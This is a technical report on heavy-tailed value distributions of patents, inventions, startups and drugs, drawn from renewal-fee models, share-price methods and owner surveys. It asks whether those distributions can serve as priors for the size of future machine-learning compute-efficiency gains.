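# Heavy-tailed values of inventions, patents and discoveries, and what they say about the size of future machine-learning improvements

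## What heavy tails are, and the question put to them

Most inventions, patents and scientific discoveries are worth little, and a small fraction of them accounts for most of the total value. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, report that the top tenth brought in between 48 and 93 percent of the returns in each of eight sets of inventions and innovations. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are far more common than under an exponential distribution.

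Inventions in machine learning include new network architectures, better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training) and better ways to split a computing budget between model size and data. They let researchers reach the same performance with less computation. Some save a few percent, and a few have saved far more. If the values of older inventions follow a known distribution, can that distribution serve as a prior for the size of the next machine-learning improvement?

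A prior is the probability distribution someone holds over an unknown quantity before considering evidence about the particular case. An insurer that has no driving record for a new customer might start from the claims of drivers of the same age in the same town. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used for the starting estimate, and the distribution of their claims is the prior. In this report, the unknown quantity is the size of the improvement from an untested training method, and part of the question is whether patents and papers belong in the reference class.

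The answer affects how seriously to take the chance of a sudden jump. If gains arrive in many small pieces, the next one will almost certainly be small, and the total will be fairly predictable. If a few large gains make up most of the total, the typical improvement is a poor guide to the sum. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ask which of these is true of language models. In an older dispute over whether AI progress comes in unusually large pieces, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias expresses doubt that it does. Borrowing a distribution from another field also has a precedent. *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applied a model of how video-game players break speed records to machine-learning benchmarks. Under that model, large sudden improvements were infrequent but possible.

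Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, analysed 6.8 million solutions to 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including AI. They found that the waiting times between new records are heavy-tailed, with most attempts falling in long periods of stasis. A field could have such waiting times and still advance in equal steps, so this finding doesn't show how large the steps are.

### The lognormal and the Pareto

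Town populations vary far more than human heights. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while New York has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest American town. Researchers mostly use two distributions to describe quantities that vary as much as town populations.

A quantity has a lognormal distribution when its natural logarithm follows the normal bell curve, and σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm. Lognormals arise when many independent factors multiply, which is a plausible account of an invention's value (the odds that it works, times the size of the market, times the margin, and so on). Take a set of inventions with a median value of $100,000. At σ = 1, one in ten is worth more than about $360,000 and the mean is about $165,000. At σ = 2, one in ten is worth more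 than about $1.3 million, the mean is about $740,000, and 84 percent of the inventions are worth less than the mean. The mean, the variance and all higher moments are finite for any σ.

Under a Pareto distribution, or power law, the chance that a value exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest value the law covers. The exponent α is called the tail index, and a lower α means a heavier tail. If m is $100,000 and α is 1.5, 3.2 percent of inventions are worth more than $1 million and 0.1 percent more than $10 million. Each further tenfold increase in value divides the share by about 32. If α is 3, those shares are 0.1 percent and one in a million. An exponential distribution with the same mean as the α = 1.5 case ($300,000) puts a similar share of inventions above $1 million, 3.6 percent, but only about one in 300 trillion above $10 million.

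The mean of a Pareto distribution is m × α/(α − 1), which grows without limit as α falls towards 1. The mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. Any real sample still has a finite average, as Newman explains, but that average can differ enormously from one sample to the next. The largest value in a sample grows roughly as the number of draws to the power 1/α, so ten times as many draws raise it about 4.6-fold at α = 1.5 and 2.2-fold at α = 3. Some models of economic growth use this property by treating each research attempt as an idea draw, a random draw from a distribution of possible productivities, and following the best draw so far.

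Real data seldom follow a power law over their whole range. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, say that more often the law holds only above some minimum, so the analyst has to choose a threshold m and fit the values above it. The usual tool is the Hill estimator, which averages log(x/m) over those values and takes the reciprocal to estimate α. This works because, for a Pareto quantity x, log(x/m) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α.

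With a threshold of $1 million, four patents worth $1.2, $1.5, $2 and $6 million have an average log excess of 0.77, so the estimate of α is 1.3. Its standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of cases, or 0.65 here. Without the $6 million patent, the estimate is 2.3. Four cases is a very small sample, but large data sets can also have few cases in the part of the tail that matters.

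### Two exponents under one name

Papers on power laws report one of two exponents and often write α for both. The tail index describes how quickly the probability of exceeding x falls as x grows. The density exponent describes how quickly the probability density falls, and it is larger by one. Clauset and colleagues, like Newman, use the density exponent. They say it typically lies between 2 and 3, which means a tail index between 1 and 2.

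Mistaking the exponent for the tail index, which is smaller by one, makes a tail look lighter than it is. Newman's exponent for citations to scientific papers, fitted to papers with at least 100 citations, is 3.04. The tail index is therefore 2.04, and the top tenth of those papers should hold about 31 percent of the group's citations. Someone who took 3.04 for the tail index would get 21 percent. The mistake is worse near a tail index of 1, below which the mean is infinite. Newman's exponent for the intensity of wars is 1.80, which gives a tail index of 0.80, so the fitted distribution has no finite mean. Someone who took 1.80 for the tail index would conclude that it has one.

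The quickest way to tell which exponent a paper uses is to check the values at which the mean is infinite. If these are 2 and below, it is the density exponent; if they are 1 and below, it is the tail index. An estimator formula that begins "1 +" is another sign of the density exponent.

### How much the top fraction holds

Concentration figures such as "the top tenth holds half" translate directly into α or σ. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the share of total value that the top fraction p holds is

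p^(1 − 1/α).

To be in the top fraction p, an invention must be worth more than m × p^(−1/α). The share of all value that lies above any level x is (m/x)^(α − 1). Substituting the first expression for x gives the top fraction's share of all value, p^((α − 1)/α). (Newman writes the exponent as (α − 2)/(α − 1) because his α is the density exponent, which is one larger than the α used here.) For the top tenth at α = 3, the share is 0.1^(2/3), or about 22 percent. At α = 1.5, it is 0.1^(1/3), or about 46 percent.

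For a lognormal the share is

Φ(σ − z),

where Φ(y) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below y, and z is the normal quantile at 1 − p, the point with probability p above it. Weighting every invention by its value leaves the bell curve of logarithms the same width but moves its centre up by σ standard deviations. The top fraction starts z standard deviations above the old centre, hence z − σ above the new one, and the area beyond that point is Φ(σ − z). For the top tenth z is 1.28, which gives 39 percent at σ = 1 and 76 percent at σ = 2. Both formulas follow from the Lorenz curves (cumulative share of the total against cumulative share of the cases) that Inoue, Ghosh and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring social inequality with quantitative methodology*, derive for the two distributions.

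| Distribution | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% | Share of top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 3 | 22% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 39% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.19 | 46% | 13% | 2.9% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 76% | 37% | 14% |

The table includes the lognormal with σ = 1.19 because it has the same top-tenth share as the Pareto with α = 1.5. By the top thousandth, the Pareto share is more than three times as large. A forecaster therefore cannot identify the family from the top-tenth share alone, and the difference matters most for the rarest and largest cases. A lognormal can also be more concentrated than a power law. The lognormal with σ = 2 has a larger share than the α = 1.5 Pareto in every column, and the Pareto share becomes larger only at around the top ten-thousandth.

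The Pareto formula covers only the cases above the threshold. If the power law applies only to the most valuable fifth of all patents, "the top tenth" in the formula means the top 2 percent of all patents, and the formula gives their share of the value held by that fifth.

Neither formula contains the median or the minimum, so top shares depend on a distribution's shape but not its scale. A set of inventions worth a few hundred dollars each and a set worth millions each can have identical top shares. Even if the distribution for training methods has exactly the same shape as the one for patents, estimating the typical size of an improvement requires data from machine learning.

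### The size of a machine-learning improvement

The size of an improvement is given here as its compute-equivalent gain, g, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a fixed performance. If the old method needs 10^21 arithmetic operations to reach some score and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^20, then g = 4.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure a model's performance at training compute C with and without an improvement, then estimate the compute C′ at which the unimproved model would match the improved one. The gain, g, is C′/C. In their toy example, an improvement helps as much as five times the training compute, so g is 5. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the compute, because many improvements help only in particular domains.

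The two procedures agree if g is the same at every scale, but g can vary with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute. Their clearest case is the move from the LSTM, an older network design for text, to the transformer, which replaced it in language modelling. Their LSTM was 7.9 times less compute-efficient than their transformer at an easy performance target, and 29 times less at a harder one, which takes more compute to reach. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, and a single value of g for it applies only at a particular scale.

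The log gain, the natural logarithm of g, is often easier to work with because the log gains of improvements that don't interfere with each other add. For example, a twofold and a threefold improvement together give a sixfold one, and their log gains sum to 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79. Taking the logarithm also changes the tail. If g follows a Pareto distribution, the log gain follows an exponential one, which by definition is not heavy-tailed. So whether machine-learning improvements are heavy-tailed depends on whether they are measured by g or by log gain.

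If a forecaster ignored all this and replaced dollars with g in the patent data, with a smallest possible value of 1, the chance that the next improvement is tenfold or better would be 3.2 percent at α = 1.5 and 0.1 percent at α = 3. The forecast would differ by a factor of 32 depending on an exponent estimated for a different quantity.

Doing better takes several steps. The forecaster first has to estimate what inventions are worth. Market prices for single inventions are scarce, so the estimates come from patent renewal fees, share prices, surveys of owners, realised returns or, failing those, citation counts. The forecaster then fits the tail, chooses between a lognormal and a power law, and decides what to do if the estimated mean is infinite. The next step is to model the search for ideas, because the inventions on record may be the best of many draws. The forecaster then converts dollar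 values into compute savings and compares the result with measured improvements, both those behind language-model training and those in the NanoGPT contest, where entrants try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The forecaster also needs to know whether anyone can pick out the most valuable ideas in advance, since a promising candidate would then deserve a different prior from an average one. The last step is to assemble a prior and test it.

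## Inferring a patent's value from renewal fees and share prices

Market prices for single patents are scarce, so economists have inferred patents' values from whether owners pay the yearly fee that keeps a patent in force, and from what investors pay for a company's shares in the days after it receives a patent. Both methods give very skewed values, and in both the highest values depend heavily on the economist's assumptions.

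### The renewal decision

In most countries a patent lapses unless its owner pays a yearly fee, which rises as the patent ages. An owner who pays $400 to keep a patent for another year presumably expects at least $400 from it. Schankerman and Pakes (1985) built a model on this idea in *Estimates of the Value of Patent Rights in European Countries*. In their model, each patent earns some return in its first year, and the return then shrinks at the same rate for all patents applied for in the same year. The owner knows all this in advance and renews as long as the year's return covers the year's fee.

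Take a made-up cohort of 1,000 patents whose returns fall by 20 percent a year and whose protection can last four years at most.

| Year | Fee | First-year return that justifies paying | Patents still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | 700 |
| 2 | $200 | $250 | 500 |
| 3 | $400 | $625 | 300 |
| 4 | $800 | $1,563 | 150 |

A patent that earns $500 in its first year and loses 20 percent of its earnings each year earns $400 in the second and would earn $320 in the third. Its owner pays the first two renewal fees, which total $300, but not the third, which is $400, and makes a profit of $600 before discounting. To justify the third fee, a patent must have earned at least $625 in its first year, because two annual declines of 20 percent reduce $625 to $400.

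An economist who has only the fees and the renewal counts can now sort the patents by first-year return. Returns were below $100 for 300 patents, between $100 and $250 for 200, between $250 and $625 for 200, between $625 and $1,563 for 150, and above $1,563 for 150. In real data the rate of decline is also unknown, and Schankerman and Pakes estimate it together with the distribution of first-year returns.

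Owners often apply for a patent before they know what the invention is good for, so it can make sense to pay a renewal fee that exceeds the year's return. Suppose a patent will earn $320 this year against a fee of $400, but there is one chance in ten that its owner finds a use worth $5,000 next year, when the fee will be $800. Renewing loses $80 this year but adds an expected $420 next year, since the owner can let the patent lapse if no use turns up. Pakes (1986), in *Patents as Options*, built a model that includes this option to renew again and fitted it to the fees and renewals of post-war patents in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. The owner in the model works backwards from the last possible renewal, because the value of renewing this year depends on the best choice next year.

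The option matters mainly for young patents. Schankerman and Pakes therefore apply the simple rule only to later renewals, citing Pakes's finding that learning and the granting process have negligible combined effects after age four in France and the UK, and after age three in Germany.

Both models estimate the value of legal protection as the owner perceives it, a point that Pakes (1989) makes about renewal data generally. A company that could have kept a process secret, or stayed ahead of its rivals without a patent, might let the patent on a very profitable invention lapse.

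### What the renewals imply

Schankerman and Pakes had records of almost every patent taken out in the three countries after 1950, about 37,000 a year in the UK and in France and 21,000 a year in Germany. Owners in the UK and France dropped more than half their patents by age eight and kept only a quarter past age thirteen, although the fees were modest. If the model is right, most patents were worth very little to their owners.

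To turn the renewal rates into dollar values, Schankerman and Pakes tried three families of distribution for the first-year returns, and the lognormal fitted best in all three countries. For the 1970 cohort, they estimated σ at 1.57 in the UK, 1.47 in Germany and 1.93 in France. They then simulated 50,000 patents per country and added up each patent's returns from age five until it lapsed, net of fees and discounted at 10 percent a year.

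Half of the British patents that reached age five were worth less than $1,861 in 1980 dollars. One in ten was worth more than $16,125, and one in a hundred more than $82,475. The German median was $5,710, the 90th percentile $45,370 and the 99th $208,061. France had fewer patents of middling value than the UK but a longer tail, with a lower 90th percentile of $13,682 and a higher 99th of $101,743.

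Much of Germany's lead came from its patent office, which granted only about a third of applications, against 83 percent in the UK and 93 percent in France. The mean value of a patent that reached age five was $19,124 in Germany and $6,963 in the UK. When Schankerman and Pakes averaged the same total value over all applications, the means were $6,502 and $4,735. A forecaster who uses a distribution of patent values is therefore also relying on the standards examiners used to select those patents, and published training methods are selected differently.

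Between 1965 and 1975, the number of British patent applications fell by 7 percent while the mean value of a surviving patent rose by 63 percent. Schankerman and Pakes let the scale of the distribution vary between cohorts but gave every cohort in a country the same σ, so their results can't show whether patent values became more or less concentrated over time.

Patent protection from age five onwards was worth only 5.6 to 6.8 percent of what businesses in the three countries spent on research, and Schankerman and Pakes conclude that most of the return on research comes from sources other than patents. Bessen (2008), in *The value of U.S. patents by owner and patent characteristics*, applied the renewal method to American patents. His estimates of their value are substantially larger than the European ones, but for companies the total was still only about 3 percent of research spending.

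Renewals are most useful for separating worthless patents from the rest. Lanjouw, Pakes and Putnam (1998) propose using renewal records to improve on plain patent counts as a measure of innovation, and estimate that this may remove half of the noise in the counts. This improvement doesn't require knowing how valuable the best patents are.

### The patents whose owners paid every fee

In the made-up cohort, 150 owners paid the last fee. Each of their patents was initially worth at least $1,563, and the renewal counts contain no further information about them.

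A lognormal with a median of $250 and a σ of 1.78 reproduces all four counts to within four patents. Under that curve, the top 150 patents earn 77 percent of the cohort's first-year returns, and one patent in a thousand earns more than $61,000. A power law fitted to the last two counts matches them just as well. Its tail index is 0.76, so its mean is infinite, and under it one patent in a thousand earns more than about $1.18 million. The counts would also be the same if the top 150 patents had each earned exactly $2,000.

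Schankerman and Pakes say that their model assigns exact values to patents renewed to the legal limit by extending the fitted lognormal, and that they chose the lognormal for its overall fit, which may not reflect how well it fits in the tail. To see how much the missing information might matter, they dropped the last one, two and three years of renewals and re-estimated the model each time. The British mean went from $6,963 to $6,686, $7,296 and $9,176, respectively. The German mean fell from $19,124 to between $17,176 and $18,094.

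They judge that none of these changes alters their conclusions, and this seems right for the conclusion that values are sharply skewed. The test gives much weaker support to the 99th percentile, because dropping three years of fees narrows the observed range only slightly and every version uses the lognormal for all values beyond it. The standard errors also assume that the lognormal is the right curve, so they cover only uncertainty about its parameters. The one on the British 99th percentile is $40,963, about half of the estimate.

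The model may also understate the tail because it assumes a common rate of decline in patents' returns. If the patents with the highest first-year returns also hold their value longest, their lifetime values are further above the median than the model implies. Schankerman and Pakes mention letting the rate vary between patents as a possible extension, but they had data only on whole cohorts, which gave them little basis for estimating separate rates.

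### From a share price to a dollar value

Share prices have no such ceiling. If investors think a new patent is worth a billion dollars, the company's market value can rise by that much. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) uses changes in share prices to value 1.8 million patents that American public companies received between 1926 and 2010. The US patent office issues patents on Tuesdays and publishes the list the same day, and trading in a company's shares picks up over the following two days. The calculation has five steps.

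1. Take the return on the company's shares from Tuesday to Thursday and subtract the return on the whole market. Call the result R.
2. Estimate how much of R came from the patent and how much from other news. Call the patent's part v.
3. Multiply v by M, the company's market value on the day before the grant.
4. Divide by the chance that the application would have failed. Investors already expected a grant with a probability of about 56 percent, so the price moves by only 44 percent of the patent's value, and the correction is 1/0.44, or 2.27.
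5. Divide by N, the number of patents the company received that day.

The second step does most of the work. Kogan and colleagues write R = v + ε, where ε is the effect of all other news. They assume that ε follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_ε. Since a patent can't be worth less than nothing, they assume that v follows the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. They also need δ, which stands for the patent's share of the variation in returns. Squared returns turn out to be about 1.5 percent larger in grant weeks than in the same company's other weeks that year, and this gives a δ of 0.0145 for every company in every year. The best estimate of v is then

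δR + √δ · σ_ε · φ(a)/Φ(a), with a = √δ · R/σ_ε,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area below a given point, as before.

One of their examples shows how much this filter reduces the estimate. In November 2001 Amazon received a patent on using shopping carts to generate recommendations, and its shares rose by 34 percent in two days, which added $900 million to a market value of about $2.6 billion. If the whole 34 percent was in excess of the market's return, σ_ε was 10 percent, and Amazon received no other patent that day, the formula attributes 1.16 percent of the company's market value to the patent, or $31 million. The correction for the expected grant raises this to $70 million.

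If Amazon's shares had not moved, the formula would have given $58 million. Share prices move so much for unrelated reasons that even a 34 percent jump counts as weak evidence, so the estimate stays close to the average the model assumes for a company of that size and volatility.

### How much of the tail is firm size

When R is zero, a patent's estimated value is roughly 0.22 × σ_ε × M/N, so it depends only on the company's volatility, its market value and the number of patents it received that day. Kogan and colleagues discuss an IBM patent on a system for reserving airplane restrooms, which IBM later stopped renewing. They say their method would assign it little economic value because IBM's return over the three days was slightly negative. But the formula gives a positive value for any return. For a company worth $200 billion with a σ_ε of 4 percent and 60 patents granted on the same Tuesday,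 an unchanged share price yields $29 million per patent.

Across the full sample, the median patent is worth $3.2 million in 1982 dollars and the mean is $10.4 million. The 90th percentile is $22 million, the 95th is $38 million and the 99th is $121 million. Kogan and colleagues think the average "seems a bit high" compared with what inventors said in a European survey, and they give the assumed distribution as one likely reason. Allowing the underlying normal distribution to have a centre other than zero lowers the median to $1.8 million.

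Dividing by the median removes the scale and leaves the shape, which is the part a forecaster might want to borrow.

| | British renewals, 1970 cohort | German renewals, 1970 cohort | US share prices, 1926–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Schankerman and Pakes | Schankerman and Pakes | Kogan and colleagues |
| Median | $1,861 | $5,710 | $3.2 million |
| Mean ÷ median | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 90th percentile ÷ median | 8.7 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
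| 95th percentile ÷ median | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| 99th percentile ÷ median | 44 | 36 | 38 |

The medians differ by a factor of hundreds, yet the ratios are close to each other and to those of a lognormal with a σ of about 1.5 or 1.6. The upper ratios in the renewal columns follow from the lognormal that Schankerman and Pakes assumed, and the share-price ratios depend heavily on company size, so the two sets of ratios are not independent measurements of the same shape.

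The paper's own results show that much of the spread in its estimated patent values comes from company size. The 99th percentile of the filtered return is 1.07 percent and the median is 0.27 percent, a ratio of only 4. The ratio rises to 38 after the return is multiplied by market value and adjusted for the number of patents. Kogan and colleagues also regress the logarithm of patent value on later citations and other variables. Citations, technology class and year together account for 20.5 percent of the variation. Adding the company's market value raises this to 70.7 percent. A version with a separate effect for each company in each year accounts for 95.2 percent, leaving less than 5 percent for differences among a company's patents in the same year.

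Some of the link between patent value and company size is surely real. A process that saves 1 percent of production costs is worth a hundred times as much to a company with a hundred times the output. Bessen, who used renewals rather than share prices, also found that the patents of large corporations were worth much more than those of small owners. This part of the spread comes from the scale at which companies use their inventions. A compute-equivalent gain doesn't depend on scale in this way, since a method with g = 2 halves the compute bill of small and large laboratories alike. A forecaster who applied the whole tail of dollar values to g would therefore be including differences in size among American companies.

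### How much comes from the assumed distribution

The model assumes that patent values within a single company and year follow the positive half of a normal distribution, which rules out a heavy tail. In that distribution, the 99th percentile is only 3.8 times the median, and the top tenth of patents holds about 26 percent of the total value. Even if a company did have a patent worth a thousand times its typical one, the model would give that value almost no probability.

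Kogan and colleagues also tried other distributions. When they assumed an exponential distribution for the patent's effect, or Cauchy distributions for both the effect and the noise, the filtered returns had a correlation of 84 to 89 percent with the original ones. Letting the normal distribution have a non-zero centre gave a correlation above 99 percent. They take this as a sign that the choice of distribution matters little, which may well be true for their main purpose of relating innovation to company growth.

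The high correlation is much less reassuring about the tail. The Cauchy distribution has a tail index of 1, so its positive half has an infinite mean, while the half-normal has a thinner tail than an exponential. Because estimates from two such different assumptions correlate this well, the correlation can't help choose between them. A cruder filter, which counts positive returns in full and sets negative ones to zero, had a correlation of only 48 percent with the original.

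The share-price reactions do contain some information about individual patents. Kogan and colleagues gave every patent a random grant date within the same year, recomputed all the values, and repeated this 500 times. The link between a patent's value and its later citations centred on zero with the random dates but was clearly positive, though tiny, with the true ones. When the comparison is between patents of the same company and year, doubling one plus the number of citations goes with about 0.3 percent more value.

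The estimate of δ is less certain than its three significant figures imply. Before late 2000, the patent office kept applications secret until it granted them, so investors may have learned about an invention and its patent on the same day. In that case δ is too high for most of the sample. To check, Kogan and colleagues compared patents from applications in November 2000 with those from December 2000, when the new rule on early publication applied. The extra volatility in grant weeks was 0.03 higher for the December group, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). But 0.03 is twice the 0.0146 they estimate for the effect itself, and a test that can't distinguish such a large difference from zero is weak evidence about whether δ is right.

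### Undervalued patents at the top

Arora, Belenzon and colleagues give the most detailed critique of the measure in *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (2024, revised April 2026). They note that, for any estimate of this kind, the variance of true values equals the variance of the estimates plus the average uncertainty that remains once the share price has reacted. That uncertainty is never zero, so the estimates must vary less than the true values. Even if every assumption in the model holds, the estimates have the right mean but too little spread and skew, so the method undervalues the best patents and overvalues the worst.

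Arora and colleagues then show how this affects comparisons between groups, such as patents by large and small teams of inventors. The original method draws the values of all of a company's patents in a given year from one distribution, so a researcher who uses its output to compare two groups has already assumed that the groups have the same mean. They extend the method to allow two distributions, and also try unfiltered share returns. In their data, the differences between groups were largest with unfiltered returns, smaller with the extended method, and smallest with the original method, as one would expect if the filter shrinks real differences.

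They say the method isn't flawed, and that researchers who adjust the standard errors can still use the values to explain later outcomes, such as what happens to a patent after its grant. But the missing spread directly affects a tail read off the distribution of estimates.

Dividing the total value equally among patents granted on the same day further underestimates the most valuable ones. If a company receives 60 patents on a Tuesday, one worth $600 million and the others worth nothing, the method would assign $10 million to each even if it measured their total value perfectly. Arora and colleagues cite Federle, Harhoff and Kreyer (2025), who divide each week's total in proportion to weights estimated from publicly known characteristics of the patents. This recovers some of the differences within a batch, but only those that the chosen characteristics can predict.

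The correction for expected grants is also the same for every patent. If investors were 90 percent sure that an important application would succeed, the right multiplier would be 10, more than four times the standard 2.27. Arora and colleagues add that using a common δ automatically raises the estimated value of patents held by companies with volatile shares, and they advise against comparing values across companies or industries.

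The filter and the equal division make the tail too thin within each company, while differences in company size and volatility make it too heavy across companies. The true 99th percentile could therefore be above or below $121 million. A tail index fitted to these values would mostly measure how market value per patent varies among American companies.

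## Asking owners and counting realised returns

Economists have also asked people what their patents were worth and added up the money that inventions brought in. Both methods are more direct than studying renewal fees and share prices. For single patents, both show that value is far more concentrated than the renewal models suggest.

### German patents that ran to full term

In *Exploring the tail of patented invention value distributions*, Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997) surveyed German patents that West German and American owners had applied for in 1977 and kept in force for the full term. By the time the patents expired in 1995, each had cost its owner DM 16,075 (about €8,200) in renewal fees. Renewal records are least informative about the value of full-term patents like these.

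The survey asked owners for the price at which they would have sold the patent, which differs from the value that a renewal decision reveals. Suppose a company earns $10 million from a patented process and would still earn $7 million if the patent lapsed and rivals copied it. Renewing the patent is worth $3 million to the company. But if it sold the patent to a rival who then enforced it, the company would lose the whole $10 million, so it would ask for at least that much. Harhoff and colleagues therefore describe their figures as approximating the value of the invention, not just of its legal protection.

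*Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) reports usable answers on 772 German and 222 American inventions. The most valuable tenth accounted for 88 percent of the total value in the German sample and between 81 and 85 percent in the American one. One German patent was worth about a billion marks.

These shares are much higher than the renewal estimates imply. The German renewal records gave roughly a lognormal with σ = 1.5. If full-term patents are the most valuable quarter of all patents under that distribution, the top tenth of them should hold about 41 percent of the group's value, or less if fewer than a quarter survive to full term. The lognormal that Schankerman and Pakes extended beyond the last fee may have had too thin a tail. The gap could also come from the different definition of value or from errors in the owners'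 answers.

### The PatVal survey

PatVal, a project funded by the European Commission, put a similar question to inventors instead of owners. Its final report, *The Value of European Patents* (Gambardella, Giuri and Mariani, 2005), covers research teams in six countries that targeted 27,531 European Patent Office patents with priority dates (usually the date of the first application) between 1993 and 1997, and received answers on 9,017, or 33 percent. The teams asked each inventor to imagine that the patent's owner had to sell it to a potential competitor, and to choose a range for its value. The values ran from less than €30,000 to more than €300 million, according to *Economist breadth of patent portfolio better than betting on one winner* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2011), an account of a talk by Gambardella.

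In a journal article also called *The value of European patents*, Gambardella, Harhoff and Verspagen use the answers to estimate a mean patent value of more than €3 million, a median of about a tenth of that, and a mode (the most common value) of a few thousand euros.

These three numbers are enough to estimate σ. In a lognormal distribution, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. If that ratio is 10, σ is the square root of 2 × ln 10, or 2.15, and the top tenth of patents holds 81 percent of the value. In the renewal and share-price estimates, the mean was only three to four times the median.

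The mode of a lognormal is the median divided by e^(σ²), which here is €300,000 divided by 100, or €3,000. This matches the published mode, but it's weak evidence for the lognormal. If the lowest band ran up to €30,000, we can't tell from the answers where in that band the most common value lies, so the published mode presumably comes from a fitted curve.

PatVal has its own problems. About 90 percent of the inventors were employees when they did the research, and many would have had to guess at their employer's profits. Owners had never used 36 percent of the patents commercially, so these had no sales on which to base an estimate. And 44 percent of the patents belonged to a group of patents that depended on each other technically or for their value, which makes the price of any one of them hard to define.

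The teams also chose extra patents that others had cited or formally opposed, to learn more about the upper tail. Such patents made up 28 percent of the population. Without a correction for this, the raw answers overstate how common valuable patents are, and Gambardella, Giuri and Mariani advise caution in generalising from the sample.

### Eight sets of returns

Surveys depend on people's judgement, whereas royalties and share prices are on record. The eight data sets behind the range of 48 to 93 percent that Scherer and Harhoff report include both kinds. Scherer and colleagues give the details:

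| Data set | Measure of return | Cases | Share of top 10% | Equivalent lognormal σ | Tail index, upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-owned patents | Owners' valuations | 772 | 88% | 2.46 | 0.87 |
| American-owned patents | Owners' valuations | 222 | 81–85% | 2.16–2.32 | 0.43 |
| Harvard patents | Royalties, 1977–1995 | 118 | 84% | 2.28 | 0.71 |
| Patents of six US universities | Royalties in single years, 1991–1994 | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 2.65–2.76 | 0.61–0.65 |
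| Startups, Venture Economics sample | Gain or loss on investment | 383 | 62% | 1.59 | 0.97 |
| Startups, Horsley Keogh sample | Gain or loss on investment | 670 | 59% | 1.51 | 0.90 |
| Newly listed technology companies | Value of investment in 1995 | 110 | 62% | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| New drugs, 1970s | Discounted profits | 98 | 55% | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| New drugs, 1980–1984 | Discounted profits | 66 | 48% | 1.23 | 1.36 |

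The two groups of drugs count as one data set. The university rows cover only licensed patents and treat patents licensed together as one case. Scherer and colleagues estimated the tail index by fitting a straight line to the upper part of each distribution, plotted on logarithmic scales. They aimed to use the top quarter of the cases, although the German fit uses only 81 patents.

The values of σ come from the formula for a lognormal's top-tenth share, Φ(σ − 1.28). Turning it round gives

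σ = 1.28 + Φ⁻¹(share),

where Φ⁻¹(share) is the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. For the later drugs, Φ⁻¹(0.48) is −0.05, so σ is 1.23. For the six universities in 1991, Φ⁻¹(0.93) is 1.48, so σ is 2.76. The whole range is therefore about 1.2 to 2.8, which is a very wide range for a forecaster. At σ = 1.23, the 99th percentile is 17.5 times the median, and at σ = 2.76 it is about 610 times the median.

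Value is most concentrated among patents, and Scherer and colleagues note that patents also cover the narrowest subject matter. Several patents often protect one drug, and a startup may depend on many inventions. Adding up several uncertain values evens out some of their differences, so value should be less concentrated among products and companies than among patents. A single change to a training method is closer in scope to a patent than to a company, which is a reason to look at the upper rows first if one uses this table at all.

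The drug figures may also be too low because their compilers applied the same profit margin to every drug's sales. If the best-selling drugs had higher margins, as Scherer and colleagues think plausible, the true distribution is more concentrated.

Only the drugs have a tail index above 1, the level above which a Pareto distribution has a finite mean. This is partly why Scherer and Harhoff doubt that investors can remove the risk by backing many projects. But a lognormal, whose mean is always finite, can give equally low indices over a limited range. Under a lognormal with σ = 2.46, a Hill estimate from the top 81 of 772 patents would be about 0.85, close to the German figure of 0.87. The same calculation gives 1.21 for the 1970s drugs, against a fitted 1.22, but the match is much worse for the American patents, at 0.72 against 0.43. Harhoff and colleagues found that a lognormal fitted the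 patent survey best. Silverberg and Verspagen return to the question in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, using methods designed for extreme values.

### Small samples and early measurements

The newly listed companies show how much a top share can depend on a few cases. Scherer and colleagues tracked a hypothetical $1,000 investment in each of 110 companies until the end of 1995, keeping the money in the NASDAQ index before the company listed and after any takeover or delisting. The investments grew to a total of $534,580, and three companies, Adobe Systems, Concord Computing and Amgen, account for 39 percent of that.

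The initial search had also missed Microsoft, where $1,000 would have grown to $129,958. Scherer and colleagues added it to a later part of their analysis, but the 62 percent in the table excludes it. Including it would raise the top tenth's share to a little under 70 percent. Errors in valuing the delisted companies, at the bottom of the distribution, matter much less. These companies were probably worth less than their last recorded prices, but they make up only 4 percent of the total, so valuing them at zero would raise the top tenth's share to about 65 percent.

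A small sample also tends to understate the population's top share, because it often misses the rare cases that hold much of the value. Scherer and colleagues simulated 100 companies whose values changed at random every month, with a standard deviation of 18.6 percent. After ten years, the logarithms of the values should have a σ of about 2.1, for which the formula gives a top-tenth share of 79 percent. In the simulation the top ten companies held 67 percent, which would imply a σ of only 1.72. One simulated sample proves little, but theory also predicts a shortfall, and several of the real samples are about as small.

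The date of measurement also matters. In the same simulation, the top ten's share rose from 31 percent after two years to 49 percent after four. The tail grew heavier among the real companies too. With Microsoft included, the tail index of the 13 most valuable companies fell from 1.25 at the end of 1987 to 0.72 in 1995, so an economist who stopped in 1987 would have reported a much thinner tail for the same companies.

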